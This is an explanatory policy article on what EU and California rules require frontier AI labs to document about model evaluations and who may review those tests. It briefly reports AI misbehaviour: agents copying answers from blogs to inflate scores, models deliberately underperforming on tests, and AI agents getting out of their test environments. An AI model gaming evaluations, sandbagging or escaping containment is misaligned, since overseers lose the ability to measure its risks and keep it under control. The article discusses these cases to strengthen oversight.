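# What governments make frontier AI labs document about model evaluations, and who may review it

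## What an evaluation record contains and who might check it

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test new models before release for bad behaviour and dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or skill at breaking into computer systems. Governments increasingly require or ask the labs to document how they ran these tests and what they found. The rules for reviewing the tests are much less settled. Laws and agreements differ on who may review them, who chooses and pays the reviewer, and what happens when the reviewer is wrong. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators who work without uniform rules and with far less power than the companies they assess.

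The practice began in July 2023, when leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments that included testing their models before release. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, made part of this mandatory by requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, many labs signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include pledges to support external red-teaming and third-party evaluation (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Labs largely decided for themselves how to account for such pledges. OpenAI's own account, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), lists six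 public reports on its systems and an agreement under which government testers in the United States and Britain examined two of its models.

### Tests, elicitation and thresholds

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used to help judge risk. The tester usually gives the model a set of questions or tasks and scores the responses using an answer key, human experts, or a second language model.

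Elicitation is the effort to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools such as a web browser, extra training or repeated attempts. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or only that the evaluators put too little effort into elicitation. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because the result then overstates the model's ability. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keep the rest unseen until the end.

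A risk threshold is a level of ability at which the lab has said it will add safeguards, delay the release or stop development. Under the framework that OpenAI described in February 2025, the company could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. Someone has to decide which test scores put a model at each level. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for labs to state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability, and whether they chose that figure before or after running the test. In its example, a model that scores below 60% on an easy laboratory quiz, the level of a science undergraduate, probably lacks expert skill, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence of that skill, so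 the model needs a harder test.

### The system card and the record beneath it

The public mostly sees the system card, the document a lab issues with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Regulators may get a fuller document, such as the Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give to the European Commission's AI Office. The test results in these documents are calculated from the evaluation record, which contains the tasks, settings, transcripts and scoring.

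A model card can leave out much of what the evaluation record contains. McCaslin and colleagues say that such documents often omit basic details of method. They also find that some labs substantially change a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice biology test into an open-ended one. That probably made the test better, but outsiders cannot compare the new score with older ones without knowing exactly what changed. *EvalCards* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the original template for model cards, which does not prescribe how to link each ability to the benchmark, prompts and metric used to measure it. Better templates would solve only part of the problem. A lab could meet all 28 of STREAM's criteria while reporting a poor test, because the standard covers the reporting and leaves readers to judge the quality of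 the test.

To re-check a result, a reviewer first needs to know which model the lab tested. Labs often test an earlier snapshot than the one they release, sometimes with safeguards on and sometimes without. The reviewer also needs the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, along with the tasks, or at least their number, a fair sample and an account of how the lab chose them. Under the government network's guidance, evaluators should list the settings they tried and discarded and give the reason for their final choice, because a reviewer who sees only the final settings cannot judge whether they were chosen fairly.

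Excluded runs are the hardest part to reconstruct from outside, because a table of results doesn't show that a run is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, therefore includes a question about whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it. The network's guidance recommends labelling every log by purpose, as debugging, development or final test. A lab that adds the labels afterwards can classify an unwelcome run as debugging, perhaps in good faith.

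Last, the reviewer needs the transcripts, which are step-by-step logs of what the model did, along with the scoring rules and the grader's decisions. Transcripts matter most when the model acts as an agent that browses, writes code and uses tools over many steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the pass rate overstated or understated an agent's ability. Some agents inflated their scores by finding the answers to hacking exercises on blogs, while a scoring bug in one test suite understated a Claude model's ability by 16%. Refusals often count as failures, although a model that declines a task may be able to do it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study of 6,390 test transcripts, also found refusals and faulty tools. That is too much text to read by hand, so evaluators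 now use AI models to scan it. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, published by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes its work on such tools with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The scanners also make mistakes, so someone has to check a sample of their output against human readings.

A complete record does not have to be public. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* separates three audiences (the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer) and proposes withholding from the public anything that amounts to instructions for building a weapon or defeating a model's safeguards. It also proposes withholding some test questions, because a model that has trained on them will score well without having the ability being tested. Under the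 STREAM proposal, a lab that redacts sensitive details from its published report shows them to an independent party, which puts a statement about them in the report. This works only if readers have reason to trust the independent party.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a lab gives its model 40 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The lab has already committed to adding safeguards before release if the model scores 40% or more. The model solves 12 tasks, or 30%. The lab reports a result below the threshold in the system card and releases the model.

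Forty tasks are not many. A 95% Wilson interval, a common way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, contains every true success rate *p* that satisfies

|0.30 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40)

and here it runs from about 18% to 45%. The threshold lies inside it. So even with a perfect record, the test has not excluded a model that belongs above the line. (Thirty solved out of 100 would have done so, barely.) The Canadian guidance wants intervals in almost every report for this reason, and NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may fail to measure uncertainty accurately.

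Now suppose the same model gets four independent attempts at each task. If its chance is 30% on every task, all four attempts fail with probability 0.7⁴, about 0.24, so the expected score rises to about 76%, nearly double the threshold. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal chances. If the model always solves the same 12 tasks and never the other 28, four attempts still give 30%. The actual score could be anywhere between 30% and 76%, and only task-by-task results from repeated runs would narrow the range. Which score matters depends on the threat, because an intruder who can fail unnoticed and try again should worry the lab more than one who gets a single chance.

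Other gaps in the record could change the verdict just as easily:

| Missing record | What it might reveal | Corrected score | Against the 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Eight failures were refusals; without safeguards the model solves five of those tasks | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | Above |
| Tasks | Ten of the failed tasks had no possible solution | 12 of 30 (40%) | At the threshold |
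| Prompts and tools | The model had no means of running code; with one, it solves eight more tasks | 20 of 40 (50%) | Above |
| Excluded runs | The lab dropped ten further tasks, and the model had solved nine of them | 21 of 50 (42%) | Above |
| Transcripts | The model copied five of its answers from a website | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | Further below |
| Scoring | The grader rejected four correct solutions over their format | 16 of 40 (40%) | At the threshold |

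Every row in this table could occur without anyone cheating. Most of the rows describe the kind of fault that Kirgis and colleagues found in real evaluations, and a reader of the system card would see 30% in every case.

### Four jobs that go by the same name

"Third-party assessment" is a loose term. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses it to cover outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying AI systems, and *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* also finds many different activities under that label. To ask who is entitled to do the work, we need to separate four jobs. "Reviewer" here means anyone outside the lab's testing team who does any of them.

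An evaluator runs new tests. In the invented case, the evaluator would bring new hacking tasks and might get 45% where the lab got 30%. This work depends on access to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5, and testers in cybersecurity and biology could work with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, which may show signs of deliberate underperformance. Not all such testing is a check on the lab, since developers also bring in outsiders simply because they lack the expertise or staff, as the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, notes.

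Someone else may read the lab's own report and the evidence behind it, without using the model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI showed reviewers its methods and results over several weeks, changed some of the procedure on their advice and published which suggestions it had turned down. A risk report, in which a lab argues from evidence that the risk from its models is at a stated level, needs the same kind of review. This takes much less work than new testing, but the reviewer sees only the record the lab hands over, and will probably miss the ten dropped tasks if they are not in it.

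An auditor checks a company's conduct and claims against stated criteria, often the company's own published rules. For example, an auditor might check whether the lab fixed the 40% threshold before it saw the result, and whether the required people approved the release. A lab that followed its procedure can pass this audit even if its test was bad. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) has recommended that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined, which in effect asks auditors to keep their own records.

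Certifying means formally stating that a model or company meets a standard, so that others can rely on the statement without going through the evidence. Frontier AI does not yet have much of a standard to certify against. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a first draft of voluntary guidance released for comment in January 2026, covers only one type of test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the wider field of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The credibility of a certificate issued under these conditions would depend mostly on the reputation of whoever signed it.

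### Four routes to standing

The most obvious source of authority to do any of these jobs is public office. Staff at CAISI and UK AISI test models as government employees, so the lab does not pay their salaries. But public office alone does not get them access. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the US institute was voluntary, whereas the AI Office in Brussels has legal powers of its own.

A public body can also appoint an outside evaluator, as the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) did in February 2025 when it picked the data-labelling company Scale AI to test models. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a partnership to develop tests that model builders could choose to take, with the results going to the government only if the builders chose to share them. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* called Scale the first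 outside evaluator "authorized" to assess models on the institute's behalf. Although that sounds like a legal status, "authorised reviewer" does not appear to be a legal term in any regime for frontier AI, though only a search of every statute could settle the point. The laws tend to have their own labels. California's, for example, uses the term "independent verification organizations" for private bodies that would employ evaluators.

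That law takes another approach, licensing or registration, in which reviewers who meet published conditions are added to an official list. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 together with a second law that creates a registry of evaluators. Elsewhere in the United States, legislators have turned to licensed auditors. In Europe, the policy group interface has urged the AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme, under which a higher body would formally recognise evaluators as competent and independent. How much a listing tells you about a reviewer depends on the conditions for entry, and *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the British technology ministry DSIT, identifies quality, skills and access to information as remaining problems in the assurance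 market.

Finally, the lab can choose a reviewer and sign a contract. Some of these reviewers now work as embedded assessors, spending a period inside the lab with access to its internal systems. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts for testing before release. Reviewers sign non-disclosure agreements and must get the company's written approval before publishing anything. The confidential material includes the outputs of unreleased models, which are most of what a reviewer would need to quote to disagree publicly. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, offers payment to all its assessors, and never makes payment depend on the findings. That last term removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable findings, but reviewers may still hope for another contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both auditor bills, says evaluators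 have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

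## The European Union's Code of Practice and the AI Office's own powers

The European Union's AI Act requires labs to document how they evaluate their most capable models, and it lets the European Commission's AI Office demand those documents or test the models itself. Most of the detail about who may review a lab's tests is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits the companies that sign it to using outside evaluators except in two situations.

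### The duties and powers in the Act

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. A company that places such a model on the EU market is its "provider". Providers have extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The extra duties concern large-scale harms such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

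Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation on the model, including how they tested it and the results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations, as well as any adversarial testing. The Annex does not mention transcripts, the number of attempts or excluded runs. A document slightly more detailed than a good system card would probably satisfy it.

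Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The article does not mention outside evaluators, but a recital refers to "internal or independent external testing". Recitals are part of the Act's preamble and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties.

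Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from October 2026, bases the involvement of external evaluators on the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce risk. The Commission's reading is defensible, because a lab that relies only on its own evaluations may not have assessed the risk adequately. But a company that has not signed the Code could reply that the Act lets it choose whether to use external evaluators, and a court may eventually have to decide.

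Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus anything else it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office could use this provision to obtain the full evaluation record, including logs that a lab never put into a report.

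The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to check whether a provider is complying when the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the Union. The AI Office must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can require access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to request changes and, in serious cases, to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

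According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. It must first share its preliminary findings and let the company respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. A lab that thinks the Commission's experts have made a mistake can therefore contest their findings, at least once they have led to a penalty.

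### What a company gains by signing the Code

The Code dates from July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, covers evaluators in any depth. Outside experts led the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but adds that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

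Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to demonstrate compliance, but does not protect it from enforcement. Until the EU has formal technical standards, the AI Act lets providers rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties. Providers that don't sign must show this by other adequate means. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned that these companies might receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office would know less about their methods. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

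OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI has since published an account of how its practices align with the Code, which Daws (2026) covers in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the fines in Article 101 are for breaches of the Act. A signatory that skips the outside evaluation it promised has not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its simplest way of showing that it complied with the Act and would need to explain why its own testing was enough.

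### What goes into a Model Report

A signatory must write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework sets out in general terms how the company will assess and reduce risk, and the company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Model Report applies that framework to a particular model.

The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the lab describes the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It compares scores across model versions and settings, and with human scores where these exist. It also describes the access and resources that its internal testers and outside evaluators had. This would help the AI Office spot low scores from testers who had too little time or poor tools.

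Signatories must also justify their decision to go ahead. In the report, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what would make that argument fail, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers do not have to disclose their choices about what counts as safe, or when to stop testing, as decisions for which they are accountable. The justification requirement partly answers this complaint, because signatories must explain some of those choices to the AI Office, though the public may never see the explanation.

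Her criticism that the AI Office enforces definitions partly set by the providers is harder to answer. Under the Code, each lab defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The lab then applies a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and other errors. In the invented example, the model solved 30% of 40 hacking tasks against a threshold of 40%, but the uncertainty interval ran up to 45%, so a lab that took the safety margin seriously could hardly treat the model as below the threshold. But the lab chose both the threshold and the size of the margin. The AI Office would therefore have to argue that those choices were inappropriate, which is much harder than showing that the lab missed a numerical requirement.

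The Code also gives the AI Office a sample of the underlying record. Each lab must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and must supply a sufficiently large number of further samples if the AI Office asks. With 40 transcripts, of which *k* contain a particular fault, the chance that five random ones include at least one faulty transcript is

1 − C(40 − *k*, 5) / C(40, 5)

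where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from *n*. Applied to the faults in the invented example, the formula gives these results:

| Fault | Faulty transcripts among the 40 | Chance that five samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| The task had no possible solution | 10 | 78% |
| The model refused | 8 | 69% |
| The model copied its answer from a website | 5 | 51% |
| The grader rejected a correct solution | 4 | 43% |
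| The lab dropped the task from the test | 0 | 0% |

Checking five samples is a reasonable way to find a common fault but is likely to miss a rare one. The AI Office would need 18 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the five copied answers, and someone would still have to recognise the copying. Taking more samples from the retained runs would not uncover the ten dropped tasks. The duty to report all relevant results ought to cover those tasks, but the AI Office would have to know to ask about them.

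The lab must send the AI Office its report by the time it places the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the lab is acting in good faith, the lab may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version at once. The interim version gives the reasons for proceeding but need not contain the detailed evaluation results, so a model could be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office sees them. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the lab to get the AI Office's approval before release.

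Labs must update a report when something seriously undermines its argument, for example a serious incident or a large gain in capability. They must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary gives a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and signatories can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Unlike the STREAM proposal for chemical and biological tests, the Code does not call for an independent party to tell readers what has been left out.

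In addition to the report, each lab must keep track of the main decisions in its risk assessment. It must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including their strategies and results, for at least ten years after the model's release. That is long enough for an investigator to return to a model well after the lab has withdrawn it. But a lab could keep this description for ten years while deleting the evaluation logs.

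### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

In addition to their own testing, signatories must have the model tested by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" before release, unless an exemption applies. To qualify, evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential business information.

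The lab applies these criteria itself and justifies its choice in the Model Report. It also selects the evaluator and normally pays them, so the meaning of "independent" matters a lot. The AI Office takes it to mean free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. That definition is easy to apply to a subsidiary, but harder to apply to a small nonprofit that gets a third of its income from one lab.

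In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help the AI Office make the test more precise. The AI Office chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July. The aim was a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants largely welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The workshop report, published on 21 October, presents the AI Office's current views, which it says may change. If the scores become public, they could work much like accreditation, although no separate body would oversee how the AI Office awards them.

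The Code has stronger protections for evaluators who study a model after its release. Signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot block or delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it.

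The lab must attach any available reports on pre-release testing by outside evaluators to its Model Report. The evaluators keep control over publication of their findings, and attaching a report does not mean that the lab endorses it. These terms apply only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. That limit matters a great deal under contracts like OpenAI's, which require reviewers to get the company's written approval before publishing. An evaluator who disagrees with the lab can probably report the disagreement to the AI Office this way, though perhaps not to anyone else. The lab must describe how the evaluator's input affected its decision, but it does not have to follow the advice.

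The Code also leaves open how much access an evaluator needs, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

### A model no more dangerous than the last one

A lab can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In general, the reference model must have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The lab must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

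The new model must then meet three conditions. The lab must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards likely to raise the risk. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could be exempt from outside testing for biological risk and still need it for hacking.

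There is a good case for this exemption. Labs release many smaller, cheaper or slightly altered versions of models they have already tested. A full outside review of each would take up the time of the few qualified reviewers, who could do more good by testing a model with new abilities. The exemption also lets a lab release a safer version quickly.

A lab should not be able to use it for a new flagship model that beats its predecessor at coding and long tasks, at least for the risks to which those skills contribute. The difficult cases are updates that look minor. Suppose the reference model and the new one each solve 12 of the 40 hacking tasks. If the results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between their true success rates is roughly

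0 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 40)

or plus or minus 20 percentage points. The new model could be substantially better at hacking and still get the same score. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 650 tasks for each model, though running both on the same tasks would usually reduce that number. The Code does tell labs to allow for measurement error with a sufficiently wide safety margin. A lab that did so with a small benchmark would have trouble claiming the exemption at all.

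A finding that a model is similarly safe can also remove other checks. The lab need not give outside evaluators access after release for a risk on which the model is similarly safe, and it need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model. The lab runs the comparison itself, and these exemptions withhold access and information that evaluators and the public might have used to find a mistake in it. The AI Office is left to check the comparison, using the justification in the Model Report and any further evidence it demands.

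*Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told a taskforce of signatories that they may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. The AI Office may be equally strict about the related exemption for similarly safe models, but the July discussion did not cover it.

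### A search that finds nobody

The other exemption applies when a lab looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The lab must start searching early, and the Code's example is an open call lasting at least 20 business days. If the search fails, the lab can proceed but must treat the missing review as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Without such a clause, a shortage of evaluators could stop a company from releasing a model even if the company had tested it carefully. The few groups with the right skills would also have great power over the timetable and price, which would hurt a small European developer more than it would hurt Google. And a lab might hire a weak evaluator just to meet the requirement, which could be worse than openly admitting that no evaluator had checked the model.

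Because the lab writes the call for evaluators, it could discourage applicants through the terms it offers. The Code requires it to give evaluators adequate access, time and resources, but sets no minimum fee. A lab could offer a short contract with strict confidentiality terms, receive no suitable applications and report that the search had failed. The AI Office would need to see the call, the applications and the reasons for rejecting them to tell a real shortage of evaluators from an unattractive offer.

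This exemption should be hard to use for well-studied risks. The AI Office found 20 organisations to invite to its July workshop, choosing them for experience in evaluating models or for work on AI governance, so a lab would struggle to convince it that nobody could test for hacking skill. A lab could argue this more plausibly for a risk that few people know how to measure, or one whose testers need a security clearance. Stricter rules on independence could strengthen the argument further, because a lab could say it was unable to appoint the groups that failed the AI Office's independence test.

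### The Commission's own experts

When the Commission orders an evaluation under Article 92, it chooses the evaluator, and the lab has no say in the contract. The experts it appoints must meet the Act's criteria for the scientific panel. They must have up-to-date expertise in AI, be independent of any provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The June workshop call expressly excludes these experts and the panel, so the scoring system covers only evaluators hired by labs.

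The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, The Brussels Times reported. It advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risk. If it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at Union level, it can issue a "qualified alert", which can lead the AI Office to evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and its members can carry out evaluations. It cannot fine a company or block a release. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser.

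Article 92 leaves the practical rules for evaluations to an implementing regulation, a more detailed legal act that the Commission adopts under the Act. In spring 2025 a network of evaluators peer-reviewed outside assessments to help the Commission prepare for this regulation, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted the draft, or in what form, so the rules described below are those of the draft.

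The draft would give the Commission broad access. It specifies that "technical means" include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission could also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. Uuk (2026) supports all of this in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. He notes that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, warned that its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 was not robust to deliberate underperformance by the model.

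Uuk objects that the draft does not make clear that the Commission can test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing only the released version may miss dangerous abilities that the safeguards hide. Employee-level access arguably already includes versions without safeguards, since lab employees use them. But signatories have promised evaluators the least restricted version after release, and it would be odd for the regulator to have a weaker claim to it than a private group. Uuk also wants the length of an evaluation to depend on the model's complexity and risk, with a right to extend it.

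The draft sets looser requirements for the experts themselves. To judge independence, the Commission would consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts from the previous 12 months. It would only have to take these factors into account, and the experts would not have to declare their interests, although members of the scientific panel must do so under a separate 2025 regulation. Uuk compares the draft with the rules at the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority, whose experts declare their interests from the past five years. He adds that by focusing on contracts, the draft leaves out research grants, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards.

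His alternative would ban all current ties to any provider and require public declarations covering three years. Experts could not take a job with a provider for 12 months after their appointment ended. Past ties would not count at first, so that people could move straight from a lab into evaluation while qualified candidates are scarce. After 2 August 2028, a conflict of interest with any provider in the preceding year would exclude an expert. Conflicts between one and three years old would matter only if they involved the company under evaluation, and would not automatically disqualify the expert.

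If the Commission wanted to appoint someone in 2029 who had left OpenAI 18 months earlier, her old employment contract would, on Uuk's account of the draft, fall outside the period that the Commission considers. Under his proposal, it would count if she were testing an OpenAI model but not an Anthropic one. The transitional period is the weakest part of the plan, since until August 2028 it would let someone evaluate OpenAI's latest model a week after leaving the company. Uuk accepts this because the alternative may be experts who know too little about how labs work, and publishing the declarations would at least let others see the connection.

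The draft also does not require publication of an evaluation's findings. Uuk asks for redacted summaries and a way for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence. Without publication, a provider could challenge the experts' mistakes in its own proceedings, but outsiders would not learn of mistakes that favour the provider.

A separate draft covers proceedings about AI systems, the finished products built on models. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* responds to this draft. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes what appears to be the same draft and reports that companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

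### The information requests since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

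The letters' title, "Simple request for information", may mislead. Under the rules that Mondaq describes for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91, which covers models, does not treat simple requests separately. A provider must supply the information and can be fined for failing to do so.

After several incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

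Access to the newest models has so far depended partly on negotiation. Clubic reported in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026. ENISA got Astra about a week after launch. It got Mythos 5 five months after Anthropic's first announcement and three months after the company agreed in principle. Clubic presents this as an early use of Article 55, which seems doubtful because that article sets out providers' duties, and the power to evaluate a model is in Article 92.

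On 6 November, while still analysing replies to its first requests, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had been involved and whether any had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, a problem that document requests cannot fix. She said formal investigations were possible, though information requests always come first.

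The AI Office is now considering evaluators who would spend longer inside the labs. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November announced a workshop for January 2027 on these embedded evaluators, who would get access similar to an employee's. It asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators, on what grounds a lab could redact or delay their reports, and whether a report should state what is missing and whether that affects its conclusions. Hungary has proposed going further by placing the EU's own safety teams inside the labs, according to Martino Lena.

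## California's disclosure law, verification standards and auditor registry

California regulates many of the same companies mainly by making them publish information. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires the largest labs to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in testing each new model. A lab can comply without using outside evaluators. Two newer laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, set conditions for private reviewers but do not require a lab to hire one.

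### The companies and risks that SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it would therefore come under the law.

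Any company that trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

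The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with plenty of investment but little revenue could train a very capable model and fail to report an incident without risking a fine under the Act.

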